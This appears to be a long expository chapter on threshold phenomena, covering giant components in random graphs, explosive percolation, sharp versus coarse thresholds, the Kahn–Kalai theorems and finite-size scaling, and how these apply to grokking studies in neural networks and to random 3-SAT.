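A random graph has n nodes but no lattice. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes has a link with probability p, independently of the others. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded the study of these graphs around 1960. The control parameter is c = pn, the mean number of links per node when n is large. The order parameter S is the share of nodes in the largest component, a component being a set of nodes connected by links.

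A short argument gives S as a function of c. A node is outside the largest component only if none of its links leads into it. The chance that it has a link to a particular other node, and that this node is in the largest component, is cS/n. The chance that this is true of none of the other nodes is about (1 − cS/n)^n, which approaches exp(−cS) as n grows. This must equal 1 − S, so

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

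S = 0 is always a solution. For small S, the right-hand side is about cS − c²S²/2, so any other solution is S ≈ 2(c − 1)/c², which is positive only if c is above 1. When c is above 1, the positive solution is the correct one because following links outwards from a node reaches more than one new node per link on average.

| c | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

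S is therefore continuous at c = 1, but it has a kink there, where its slope changes from 0 to 2. S grows more gradually past its critical point than the cooling magnet's magnetisation does. At 1% past the critical point, S is 0.02, while the magnetisation is 0.17.

The change is still large in absolute numbers. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, states Erdős and Rényi's theorem that the largest component has at most a constant times ln n nodes when c is below 1, and a fixed share of all n nodes when c is above 1. Mathematicians call the largest component in the second case the giant component. In a graph with a million nodes, the largest component has a few dozen nodes at c = 0.5 and about 583,000 at c = 1.5.

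### Explosive percolation

In 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether a different way of choosing links could move the critical point. In his version, each step draws two possible links at random and a rule picks one to add. The product rule multiplies the sizes of the two components that each link would join, and picks the link with the smaller product. This favours links between small components and delays the emergence of a giant one.

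Simulations suggested that the rule also made the largest component grow more abruptly. In 2009, Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer conjectured that, in a network of n nodes, this component grows from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 in at most 2n^(2/3) steps. With a million nodes, it would grow from 1,000 nodes to 500,000 while the rule added at most 20,000 links, or 0.02 per node. With a billion nodes, the limit would be 0.002 links per node. If the number of links per node kept shrinking towards zero as networks got larger, S would jump in the limit. Researchers called this explosive percolation.

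*Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) reports that component sizes at the threshold followed power laws, which is typical of a continuous transition rather than a jump. Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues argue in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous* (2010) that a closely related rule gives a continuous curve, on which S grows as the distance past the critical point raised to the power 0.0555.

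Such a small exponent explains how simulations could mislead. If S equaled the distance from the critical point to the power 0.0555 exactly, it would be 0.68 at a distance of 0.001 and still 0.46 at a distance of a millionth. It would fall below 0.1 only within 10⁻¹⁸ of the critical point. Since each new link moves the input by 1/n, observing this would take a graph with at least 10¹⁸ nodes.

In *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved that the transition is continuous for the product rule and every other rule that chooses among a fixed number of random nodes at each step. They considered the earlier physics argument far from a proof, partly because it assumed continuity at the start.

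Their own proof assumes a jump and derives a contradiction. If S jumps, the nodes that suddenly merge must already be in fairly large components shortly before, because a few links cannot join that many nodes from tiny components. But those components cannot be too large, or they would have merged into a giant component earlier. So at some time before the jump, a fixed share of all nodes is in components with between k and Bk nodes, where B is a constant. Many of these components remain unchanged until the jump. The same reasoning applies to components with between Bk and B²k nodes, and so on. If each size range still holds 5% of the nodes at the time of the jump, then 21 ranges hold 105% of them, which is impossible.

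The proof rules out a jump, but the curve could still be extremely steep. It guarantees that the growth takes at least some fixed fraction of n steps, but that fraction is too small for any simulation to detect. Riordan and Warnke also could not show that, under the product rule, S converges to a single curve as n grows.

### Properties that more links cannot destroy

Many questions about a random graph have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is connected (every node can reach every other along links) or contains a triangle. The output is then P, the probability that the answer is yes. A property is monotone if adding links can never destroy it. Being connected and containing a triangle are monotone, but having an odd number of links is not.

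For a monotone property, P rises from 0 to 1 as p does. The critical probability p_c is the value of p at which P is one half. A threshold function is a function p₀(n) such that, as n grows, P tends to 0 if p/p₀ tends to 0, and P tends to 1 if p/p₀ tends to infinity.

Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved in 1987 that every monotone property has a threshold function. Perkins (2024) gives a short modern proof in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*. Suppose that at some p, a random graph has the property with probability 10%. If we combine the links of K independent random graphs with that p, we get a random graph in which each pair has a link with probability at most Kp. The combined graph lacks the property only if all K graphs lack it, which has probability at most 0.9^K. For K = 22 this is just under 10%. So the property's probability rises from 10% to 90% while p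 grows by a factor of at most 22, for any monotone property and any graph size.

As with pass-or-fail marking, the probability P can change sharply where the quantity being tested changes smoothly. In a very large random graph, the probability that the largest component contains at least half the nodes rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around an average degree of c = 1.39, but the fraction of nodes in that component, S, increases smoothly through 0.5 there.

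### Sharp and coarse thresholds

A factor of 22 is a broad range. Some properties do much better as n grows, and others never do.

For connectivity, the last obstacle is almost always an isolated node, one with no links. If p = (ln n + a)/n, the expected number of isolated nodes is about n·exp(−pn) = exp(−a). The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, so the chance of having none is exp(−exp(−a)). This is also the probability that the graph is connected, because Erdős and Rényi showed that, with probability tending to 1, the link that reaches the last isolated node also connects the whole graph. The probability is 10% at a = −0.83 and 90% at a = 2.25, so the transition is about 3.1/n wide. Connectivity has a sharp threshold because this width, as a fraction of the threshold's location, is about 3.1/ln n, which shrinks as n grows.

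When p = a/n, the expected number of triangles is about a³/6, because there are about n³/6 sets of three nodes and each forms a triangle with probability p³. As n grows, the number of triangles approaches a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at least one approaches 1 − exp(−a³/6). This limit reaches 10% at a = 0.86 and 90% at a = 2.40. The threshold is coarse because the ratio between these two values of a, about 2.8, does not shrink as n grows.

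The table gives the factor by which p must grow for P to go from 10% to 90%, according to these limiting formulas.

| Nodes | Connected | Contains a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 2.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.24 | 2.80 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.16 | 2.80 |

The triangle's transition is narrower in absolute terms, with a width of about 1.5/n compared with 3.1/n for connectivity. It is coarse because its location, about 1.6/n, shrinks as fast as its width. Sharpening can also be slow. The width for connectivity falls to 5% of its location only when the graph has about 6 × 10²⁶ nodes.

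The two properties differ because their expected counts change at different rates as p grows. In both cases, P goes from 10% to 90% as the expected count changes about 22-fold, between 0.105 and 2.30. The expected number of triangles grows as p³, so p must grow by a factor of the cube root of 22, or 2.8. The expected number of isolated nodes falls exponentially with pn, so pn only has to rise by ln 22, or 3.1, which is a small relative change when pn is large. The expected number of links is proportional to p, so for the property of having at least one link, p must grow by nearly the full factor of 22 that the Bollobás–Thomason argument allows.

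### Why symmetry makes thresholds sharp

These calculations require knowing the obstacle. To explain sharpness in general, mathematicians study the influence of each pair of nodes, which is the probability that the pair is pivotal. A pair is pivotal in a given graph if the property holds with a link between the two nodes and fails without one.

Suppose each pair had its own link probability. Raising one of them by a small amount d changes the answer only if that pair is pivotal, so P rises by d times the pair's influence. Raising all of them together adds up these effects:

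dP/dp = the sum of all influences.

This is the Margulis–Russo formula. The sum, called the total influence, is the expected number of pivotal pairs, so a steep curve requires many pivotal pairs on average.

Multiplying the slope by p gives the slope of P against ln p, which measures sharpness relative to the threshold's location. For containing a triangle, this slope is about 1.04 at the critical probability for any n. For connectivity, it is about 4.9 for a million nodes and 7.3 for a billion, and it grows in proportion to ln n.

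Symmetry puts a lower limit on the total influence. In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that if N independent fair coins decide a yes-or-no outcome, and neither answer is very unlikely, some coin has an influence of at least a constant times (ln N)/N. If all the coins play the same role, they all have at least this influence, so the total is at least a constant times ln N. A later theorem extends the result to biased coins. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) explains that combining that theorem with the Margulis–Russo formula quickly gives Ehud Friedgut and Kalai's 1996 result that the transition width of a symmetric monotone property is at most a constant divided by ln N.

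Every graph property is symmetric in this sense, because it doesn't depend on how the nodes are labelled, and relabelling can turn any pair of nodes into any other. A voting rule is symmetric if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the voters puts the first in the second's place without changing the rule.

Some symmetric rules have much sharper thresholds than the guarantee requires, while others barely meet it. In the majority vote described earlier, the transition width for a million voters is 0.13 percentage points. Another rule divides the voters into 62,500 tribes of 16, and Alice wins if at least one tribe supports her unanimously. This rule is also symmetric, but her chance of winning goes from 10% to 90% as her support rises from 43.6% to 52.8%. That width of about 9 points is close to the broadest that symmetry allows. When opinion is evenly split, the expected number of pivotal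 voters is about 800 under majority rule and about 12 under the tribes rule.

Bounding the width by a constant over ln N is also of little use for thresholds at very small p. A graph with a million nodes has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so ln N is about 27. If the constant were 1, the bound would be 0.04, over 20,000 times the p at which triangles appear. Friedgut and Kalai's results still give a sharp threshold if p_c falls towards zero more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n, according to *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* (2026). This covers a p_c of 1/ln n, for example, but not the thresholds for triangles or connectivity, so symmetry alone cannot explain why the triangle threshold is coarse and the connectivity threshold is sharp.

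### Coarse thresholds have local causes

Friedgut showed in 1999 that if a monotone graph property has a coarse threshold, it is almost the same as containing at least one small graph, such as a triangle, from a fixed, finite list. Connectivity is not close to any property of this kind, because no small part of a graph guarantees that the whole is connected, so its threshold is sharp.

In an appendix to Friedgut's paper, Jean Bourgain proved a similar result for structures other than graphs. If the threshold is coarse, the presence of some set of bounded size raises the probability of the property by at least a fixed amount. *Sharp thresholds for Ramsey properties* (2022) explains that a few well-chosen elements can then produce the property at once, while a small proportion of extra random elements hardly helps.

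One way to test this is to make each of the two changes separately to a random graph with a million nodes, with p set so that the property has a 50% chance of holding.

| Property | After adding three links chosen in advance | After raising p by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a triangle | 100% | 55% |
| Connected | 50% | 71% |

Three links can form a triangle by themselves, but they don't help connect a graph unless they touch an isolated node, which is extremely unlikely when someone chooses them without seeing the graph.

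The converse also holds. Suppose that whenever a property holds, some set of at most k links is enough to guarantee it. Deleting each link with probability one half has the same effect as halving p. The guaranteeing set survives with probability at least 1/2^k, so P at p/2 is at least 1/2^k times P at p. For a triangle, which has three links, this fraction is one eighth. As long as k stays fixed, halving p cannot make P vanish, so the threshold cannot be sharp.

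Friedgut's theorem relies on the symmetry of graphs, and Bourgain's shows that a helpful set exists but doesn't describe the whole property. Friedgut conjectured that the full description holds for every monotone property, symmetric or not. In a September 2026 preprint, *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, Liu and Meng claim to prove this by showing that if the slope of P against ln p is bounded, the property is close to one that small sets guarantee. Their motivating example is "at least one of n switches is on", with p = 1/n. Whether this is true depends on all n switches, but a single switch that is on is enough to prove it. One step of the proof chooses randomly between two operations, an idea they credit to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

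The bound on the size of those sets, exp(C(K + 1)²/ε²), is enormous. Here K limits the total influence (weighted by the chance that redrawing a link changes it), ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is e^(400C), so "small" means only that the size does not grow with n. Friedgut's theorem is similarly weak for finite systems. For random satisfiability problems, Perkins reports that the general theorems bound the relative width by a constant over ln ln n. If the constant is 1, this bound is 0.38 for a million variables and 0.25 for 10²³.

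Mathematicians can use the theorem to prove that a threshold is sharp without knowing where it is. A graph is 3-colourable if three colours are enough to give linked nodes different colours. Achlioptas and Friedgut proved that this property disappears at a sharp threshold. Almost all random graphs with an average of 4 links per node are 3-colourable, and almost none with an average above 5.42 are. Nobody has found the exact threshold, or even proved that it settles at one value as n grows instead of drifting within that range. According to Perkins, this is the only problem still open from Erdős and Rényi's original paper on the evolution of random graphs.

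### Locating a threshold by counting

Expected counts give an easy lower bound on p_c. If the expected number of triangles is below one half, the chance of finding one is also below one half. But a large expected count does not guarantee that a copy exists. Park's example uses a graph H with four nodes and five links, and a second graph that adds a tail to H, which is an extra node attached by one link.

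Ignoring constant factors, the expected number of copies of H is n⁴p⁵, and that of H with a tail is n⁵p⁶. With a trillion nodes and p = 10^(−9.8), the expected number of copies of H is 0.1, so there is probably no copy, with or without a tail. Yet the expected number of copies with a tail is about 16, because each copy of H, when one exists, has about 160 tails. The correct threshold for H with a tail therefore comes from counting copies of H, its rarest part.

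Kahn and Kalai generalised this idea in 2006. A cover of a property is a list of link sets such that every graph with the property contains at least one set on the list. The expected number of these sets that appear in the random graph is the sum of p^|S| over the sets S on the list, where |S| is the number of links in S. If this sum is at most one half for some cover, P is also at most one half. The expectation threshold q is the largest p for which such a cover exists, so q cannot exceed p_c.

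They conjectured that p_c is never much larger than q, although they wrote that "it would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is not true". Park and Pham (2022), in *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, proved that

p_c ≤ K·q·log ℓ,

where K is a constant and ℓ is the number of links in the largest minimal example of the property (one that loses the property if any link goes). Tran and Vu (2023), in *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, cut the proof to about a page and found that K can be about 4.

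For a triangle, ℓ is 3, so q gives the correct order of magnitude for p_c. The logarithm is needed for a perfect matching, a set of links that pairs off all the nodes. Here q is of order 1/n, but p_c is of order (ln n)/n, because no perfect matching can exist while any node is isolated.

Calculating q is difficult because it requires ruling out every low-weight cover. An earlier theorem by Keith Frankston, Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park avoids this. If an example of the property can be chosen at random so that any k given links all appear in it with probability at most about r^k, then p_c is at most a constant times r·log ℓ. A uniformly random perfect matching contains k given links with probability at most (e/n)^k, so the theorem gives the order of the perfect-matching threshold in one line. Perkins notes that this weaker theorem has been enough for every known application.

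One application was to Latin squares, n × n grids in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. Suppose each cell allows each symbol with probability p. The problem is to find how large p must be for a Latin square using only allowed symbols to exist. Before these methods, the best upper bound on p_c was a constant slightly below 1. Ashwin Sah, Mehtaab Sawhney and Michael Simkin lowered it to roughly 1/n, up to factors smaller than any power of n. This bound was low enough to prove, using Friedgut's theorem, that the threshold is sharp. Later work showed that p_c is of order (ln n)/n.

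Park and Pham's theorem gives a range for p_c but doesn't determine whether the threshold is sharp. It applies both to containing a triangle, which has a coarse threshold, and to connectivity, which has a sharp one. The range can also be far wider than the transition. For perfect matchings in a graph with a million nodes, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of several dozen. Perkins treats finding p_c, deciding whether the threshold is sharp, and measuring its width as separate tasks, and knows of no general principle for the third.

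Sometimes the theorem doesn't help locate the threshold either. *When do the Kahn-Kalai Bounds Provide Nontrivial Information?* (2024) studies cases, such as majority voting, where the upper bound shows only that p_c is below 1. For majority voting, the cover consisting of every bare majority shows that q is at least about ¼. With a million voters, this puts the upper bound above 10, which doesn't narrow down p_c because a probability can't exceed 1.

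Kahn and Kalai's original conjecture for graphs, which is stronger and remains open, replaces q with a number that is much easier to calculate. This number comes from counting only the parts of the graph one is looking for, as with H and its tail. Dubroff, Kahn and Park made the first major progress in *On the "second" Kahn–Kalai Conjecture* (2025). In *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture* (2026), Tran proved the conjecture for trees and for graphs that are dense relative to their best-connected node. For all other graphs, Tran's bound is larger than the conjectured one by a single logarithmic factor.

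### What the theorems require

All of these results require monotonicity. Having an odd number of links, for example, is not a monotone property. Its probability rises to about one half when p is a few times 1/N, where N is the number of pairs, and stays there until p is almost 1, so there is no transition from "almost never" to "almost always". The Bollobás–Thomason argument fails here because laying one graph with an odd number of links on another can give an even number. The theorems therefore apply to a real system only if more of the input can never undo the output.

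They also need independent links. Suppose a single switch turns all the links on with probability p and leaves them all off otherwise. Each link is still present with probability p, but the graph is connected with probability p too, so the transition width is 0.8 at every size. Links in real networks often depend on each other more weakly. In a random geometric graph, for example, the nodes are random points on a sphere and two nodes are linked if they are close enough, so two neighbours of the same node are likely to be neighbours of each other. For points on a circle, every monotone property has a threshold function, but Perkins lists the general case as an open conjecture. Achlioptas's rules also make each link depend on earlier ones, which is why explosive percolation needed its own proof.

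The links can have different probabilities, at least for locating a threshold. Bryan Park and Jan Vondrák extended Park and Pham's theorem to unequal probabilities, as *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications* (2026) describes.

Sharpness needs one more condition, which depends on where the threshold is. If p_c stays away from 0 and 1, symmetry is sufficient. Without symmetry, one element can decide the outcome. For example, if a single voter chooses the winner, the probability of winning is p and the width is 0.8, no matter how many other people vote. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (2018) notes that any property that depends on a fixed number of elements has a coarse threshold. If p_c falls towards zero like a power of 1/n, symmetry is not enough, as in the triangle example, and we must also rule out a local cause. A large system that fails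 as soon as any three neighbouring parts fail together therefore has a coarse threshold in the failure rate of its parts, however many parts it has.

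## Measuring whether a transition narrows as the system grows

The conditions of the random-graph theorems are hard to verify in a real system, but a researcher can measure the transition in systems of several sizes. Finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics, predicts how the transition's width should shrink as the system grows if the infinite system has a threshold.

### How size limits sharpness

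The correlation length ξ is the distance over which the parts of a system are statistically related. In percolation just below the critical probability pc, it is roughly the breadth of the largest common clusters. Near a continuous transition it grows as a power of the distance to the critical point:

ξ ∝ |p − pc|^(−ν).

The power ν is a critical exponent. In two-dimensional percolation it is 4/3, so halving the distance to pc makes the clusters about 2.5 times as wide.

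In a lattice L channels across, no cluster can be broader than L. Once p is so close to pc that ξ reaches L, the lattice can no longer behave like an infinite one, and the output changes gradually. Setting ξ = L gives the size of this critical window:

|p − pc| ∝ L^(−1/ν).

The finite-size scaling hypothesis is that only the ratio L/ξ matters. Raising that ratio to the power 1/ν gives |p − pc|L^(1/ν), so the output y follows a single curve f at every size:

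y = f((p − pc)L^(1/ν)).

The transition width is therefore proportional to L^(−1/ν). With ν = 4/3, L^(−1/ν) is 0.18 for L = 10, 0.032 for L = 100 and 0.0056 for L = 1,000.

A random graph has no distances, so the width of its transition depends on the number of nodes, n. When the mean number of links per node is 1 + ε, the giant component has about 2εn nodes. At 1 − ε, the largest components have about 1/ε² nodes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. These two sizes are similar in the critical window, so the window's width is proportional to n^(−1/3). The value of n^(−1/3) is 10% for a thousand nodes, 1% for a million and 0.1% for a billion.

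A first-order transition narrows faster. The free-energy difference between its two states is proportional to the number of parts, so the width falls as 1/n, as in the earlier example of N rigidly coupled spins. The table compares these transitions with two from the previous section. The first three rows omit a constant factor, and the last two give the width relative to the threshold's location.

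| Transition | Width | n = 10³ | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Percolation in two dimensions (n = L²) | n^(−3/8) | 0.075 | 0.0056 | 0.00042 |
| Giant component | n^(−1/3) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Connected graph | 3.1/ln n | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Graph contains a triangle | Constant | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A transition that has the same width at every system size, like the one in the last row, is a coarse threshold or a steep smooth curve.

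### Estimating the exponent

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Measure the curve at four or more sizes, with closely spaced inputs near the transition.
2. Find where the curves cross. At p = pc the formula gives f(0) for every L, so all the curves should pass through one point. If the crossing keeps moving as the sizes increase, the systems are too small or there is no common threshold.
3. Plot y against (p − pc)L^(1/ν), and adjust pc and ν until the curves coincide. This is called data collapse.
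4. Repeat the fit on resampled data, and again without the smallest sizes, to estimate the error in ν.
5. Predict the curve for a larger system that was not part of the fit, then measure it.

Some outputs must also be rescaled vertically. In two-dimensional percolation, the largest cluster's share of the lattice falls as L^(−5/48) at pc, so an analyst must multiply it by L^(5/48) before looking for a crossing.

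The method works well on percolation. *Percolation through Voids around Overlapping Spheres* (2012) simulated the gaps between randomly placed spheres. Curves for boxes 6, 9 and 13.5 units across met at one point, and the best collapse gave ν = 0.92, within 5% of the accepted three-dimensional value of about 0.88. *autoScale.py* (2009), the guide to a program that automates the fit, gives a two-dimensional example in which the curves separate once the rescaled distance exceeds about 1, so points farther out should not influence the fit.

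An investigator with only one sample can sometimes compare regions of different sizes within it. *Geometrical Phase Transition on WO3 Surface* (2010) used boxes of different sizes from microscope images of a tungsten oxide surface. The curves for these boxes also crossed at one point.

The precision of an estimate of 1/ν depends largely on the range of sizes measured. If an analyst measures widths at two sizes, each with a 10% error, the error in 1/ν is about 0.14 divided by the natural logarithm of the size ratio. The error is 0.20 for a doubling of size, 0.06 for a tenfold range and 0.03 for a hundredfold range.

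### A precise exponent that was wrong

A good collapse can still give the wrong exponent, as happened with random k-SAT. In this problem, a formula imposes m conditions, called clauses, on n true-or-false variables, with k variables in each clause. For k = 3, random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one as m/n rises past about 4.2.

Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to computer experiments on such formulas, as did Kirkpatrick and Selman in *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions* (1994). They assumed that the transition's width in m/n is proportional to n^(−1/ν) and found ν = 1.5 ± 0.1 for 3-SAT. Wilson later proved in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* that, if ν is well defined, it must be at least 2 for every k. He also warns that this ν is not the correlation-length exponent, because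 it refers to the number of variables. On the same scale, the exponent is 8/3 for two-dimensional percolation and 3 for the giant component.

Wilson's proof relies on clauses that cannot affect the outcome. If a variable appears in only one clause, it can be set to satisfy that clause without affecting any other. Wilson calls such a clause a bystander. Two random formulas with the same m contain different numbers of bystanders by chance, and so different numbers of clauses that matter. This difference is typically proportional to √n, so the transition must extend over at least a constant times √n clauses, which is a width of at least order 1/√n in m/n.

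This effect is hard to see in small formulas because they contain almost no bystanders. Near the 3-SAT threshold, each variable appears in 12.6 clauses on average, and only about one clause in 100,000 is a bystander. A formula with 300 variables has about 1,260 clauses, so it usually has none. By Wilson's lower limit, the chance of a solution falls from 90% to 10% over at least 0.0012√n clauses. A transition exactly n^(1/3) clauses wide, as an exponent of 1.5 would allow, would satisfy that limit until n reached about 3 × 10¹⁷. The true exponent could become visible at much smaller n, since the proof counts only the simplest kind of bystander.

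A small term that shrinks slowly can distort a fit over a large range of sizes. Suppose the width is n^(−2/3) + 0.1n^(−1/2), so the true exponent ν in the scaling n^(−1/ν) is 2. Measurements at n = 10 and n = 100 give 1.56, and even those at a million and a hundred million give only 1.76. Resampling would not reveal the error because it measures only noise. Leaving out the smallest sizes would reveal it only if the remaining range were long enough for the fitted exponent to change.

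The same experiments gave a closer estimate for 2-SAT, 2.6 ± 0.2. Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues proved in *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* that the correct value is 3, as for the giant component. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) reports that uncontrolled finite-size effects often trouble numerical studies of other threshold problems too.

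### What blurs the transition in real systems

Critical points vary between real samples. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the average curve will be at least 0.026 wide, however large each sample is. That is far more than the factor of 0.0056 for percolation at L = 1,000. An analyst who averages the curves before measuring their width could mistake a sharp threshold for a steep smooth curve.

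Aligning each sample at its own transition point can make the curves collapse. *Crossover Finite-Size Scaling Theory and Its Applications in Percolation* (2024) found that curves for explosive percolation collapsed well when aligned this way, but not around the infinite system's critical point, because some samples had their transition too far from it.

Random variation can also hide a jump. The 3-core of a graph is the largest part in which every node links to at least three others in that part. As links are added one at a time, the 3-core almost always jumps from nothing to a fixed share of the graph when a single link arrives. But Wilson shows that the number of links at which this happens varies between graphs by at least order √n. The curve averaged over graphs therefore narrows no faster than 1/√n, even though almost every graph has a jump. So a width that shrinks more slowly than 1/n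 does not rule out a first-order transition.

Large systems also take longer to settle near a continuous transition. In the usual simulation of a two-dimensional Ising magnet, making the lattice ten times as wide increases the settling time about 150-fold. If an experimenter waits the same amount of time at every size, correlations spread only part of the way across the largest lattices. These lattices then behave like smaller ones, and the transition seems to stop narrowing.

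### What size means for a neural network

Finite-size scaling needs a measure of system size and a separate control parameter. For a neural network, the size could be its width, its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of concepts in the task. A plot of test scores against model size cannot by itself show whether a transition narrows, because it uses model size as the control parameter and has no second variable to serve as the size. An analyst could instead plot scores against the amount of training data, with one curve for each model size.

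In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to using width, depth or parameter count as measures of system size, because changing these produces a different kind of model. They prefer to enlarge the task and keep the network fixed. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it does not tell forecasters what happens in larger models.

If system size is measured by the number of concepts, the comparison must allow for a shift in the threshold. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language of entities and properties, and modelled learning as links forming between the two groups. Such a network gains a giant component when the number of links is about the square root of entities times properties, so quadrupling the properties doubles the links required. In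 the experiments, adding properties delayed the transition but left the shape of the curve very similar. Such a delay is a change in the transition's location and isn't evidence of narrowing.

### Rescaled learning curves

Most of the recent size-scaling studies are about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The usual task is addition modulo p, which is addition on a clock with p hours.

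Bi and colleagues used primes p from 53 to 397 as the system size and the share of all p² sums in the training set as the control parameter. For the order parameter, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrated in five directions. The curves of this measure against training share steepened as p increased and crossed near the same share. Variation between runs peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off.

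This is good evidence of narrowing within that range, but the threshold is less certain. The crossing was at 0.390 in the first set of experiments and 0.418 in a second set with larger primes, a bigger difference than the 0.019 spread of individual crossings within the second set. Training stopped after at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At a training share of 0.4, that allows only about 325 passes through the data for the largest prime, but more than ten thousand for the smallest. If generalisation depends on the number of passes, models trained on the larger tasks had less chance to generalise before training stopped. Bi and colleagues considered their range, a factor of 7.5, too short for a reliable exponent, and they could not determine whether the transition was first-order or continuous.

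Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, estimated an exponent. They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on seven values of p, in 350 runs, and used training time as the control parameter. They measured width as the relative spread between runs in the time to reach 50% test accuracy. This width fell as p^(−1/ν) with ν = 1.40, and the accuracy curves collapsed onto one another best at ν = 1.50.

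However, Chen and colleagues centred the curves for each p on the average transition time for that p, so the collapse does not test whether the curves share a critical point. Their networks also trained on half of all p² sums, so the training set grew with p, and more data could make runs more alike without any critical point. Simple averaging does not fully explain the result either, because it would make the spread fall as 1/p, faster than the p^(−0.71) they measured.

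Two other papers vary the network and rescale a different quantity, the size of bursts of change in the gradients that guide training. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measured these bursts at eight model scales. When burst sizes were divided by N^D, where N is the model scale and D is about 1, their distributions collapsed onto one curve. But D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 during training, so the fitted value averages over two regimes. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports the same problem with its value of 1.02. Neither collapse shows that the transition to correct answers narrows.

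*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters. Its control parameter is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It compares the sizes at only three weight decay settings, which the paper acknowledges is too few for a collapse.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) studied a different transition in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off a random share of the neurons during testing. More training data reduced the error measure when few neurons were off and increased it when many were off. The curves for 10,000 to 60,000 training images crossed when about 60% of the neurons were off.

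Two scaling laws fitted these curves about equally well. A power law gave ν = 8.1 with an error of 27.4, and a law in which the width shrinks with the logarithm of the data had a slightly lower error of 26.6. In both fits, the width shrank by only about 20% over the whole range. Even at 60 million images, the power law predicts a width 43% of that at 60,000, and the logarithmic law predicts 54%. A large fitted ν is a hint of logarithmic narrowing. For example, fitting a power law to the connected graph in the table above gives an exponent of about 10 between n = 10³ and n = 10⁶, and about 20 between 10⁶ and 10¹².

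Neither collapse was close by statistical standards. The error is a reduced chi-squared, which should be near 1 if the curves coincide within their measurement errors. A value of 27 means the curves typically differ by about five times those errors, and the fits were even worse for networks trained with more of their neurons switched off.

Curves from systems of different sizes can also collapse closely onto one another when there is no threshold. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, using more data for larger models. They subtracted the estimated lowest possible loss from each loss curve, then divided the result by its final value. The rescaled curves coincided, in some cases more closely than the unscaled curves of a single model trained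 from different random starting points.

Smooth power laws explain this result. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−a) + N^(−b) after t tokens of training for a model with N parameters. If training always ends when the first term is r times the second, the rescaled loss is

(r·x^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1),

where x is the share of training completed. N has dropped out, so the curves collapse exactly, but the loss has no jump or kink and its fall takes up the same share of training at every size.

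## Reading difficulty thresholds in satisfiability and other reasoning problems

Random 3-SAT, where a good fit gave the wrong exponent, is also the standard example of a problem that is hardest near a threshold. Researchers have since looked for similar thresholds in how well language models reason.

### When a solution exists

Each clause of a 3-SAT formula lists three conditions on true-or-false variables, at least one of which must hold. For example:

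(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or not D).

Setting B and C to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever A and D are. Each clause fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it rules out two of the 16 possible assignments to all four variables. No two clauses rule out the same assignment, so ten solutions remain.

Now take a random formula with n variables and αn clauses. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and there are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

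2^n · (7/8)^(αn) = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

In a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and αn clauses, the chance of at least one solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, which is 2^n(7/8)^(αn). If α is above ln 2/ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, this expected number tends to zero as n grows, so almost no large formula has a solution.

The true threshold seems to be lower, at about 4.267 clauses per variable according to methods from statistical physics. At that ratio, formulas with 100 variables have about 220,000 solutions on average, yet many have none. A minority of formulas with very many solutions raises the average, as in the example of the graph H and its tail.

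Experiments support a threshold in this region. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992) reports that as formulas grew, the share with a solution rose at every ratio below 4.2 and fell at every ratio above it.

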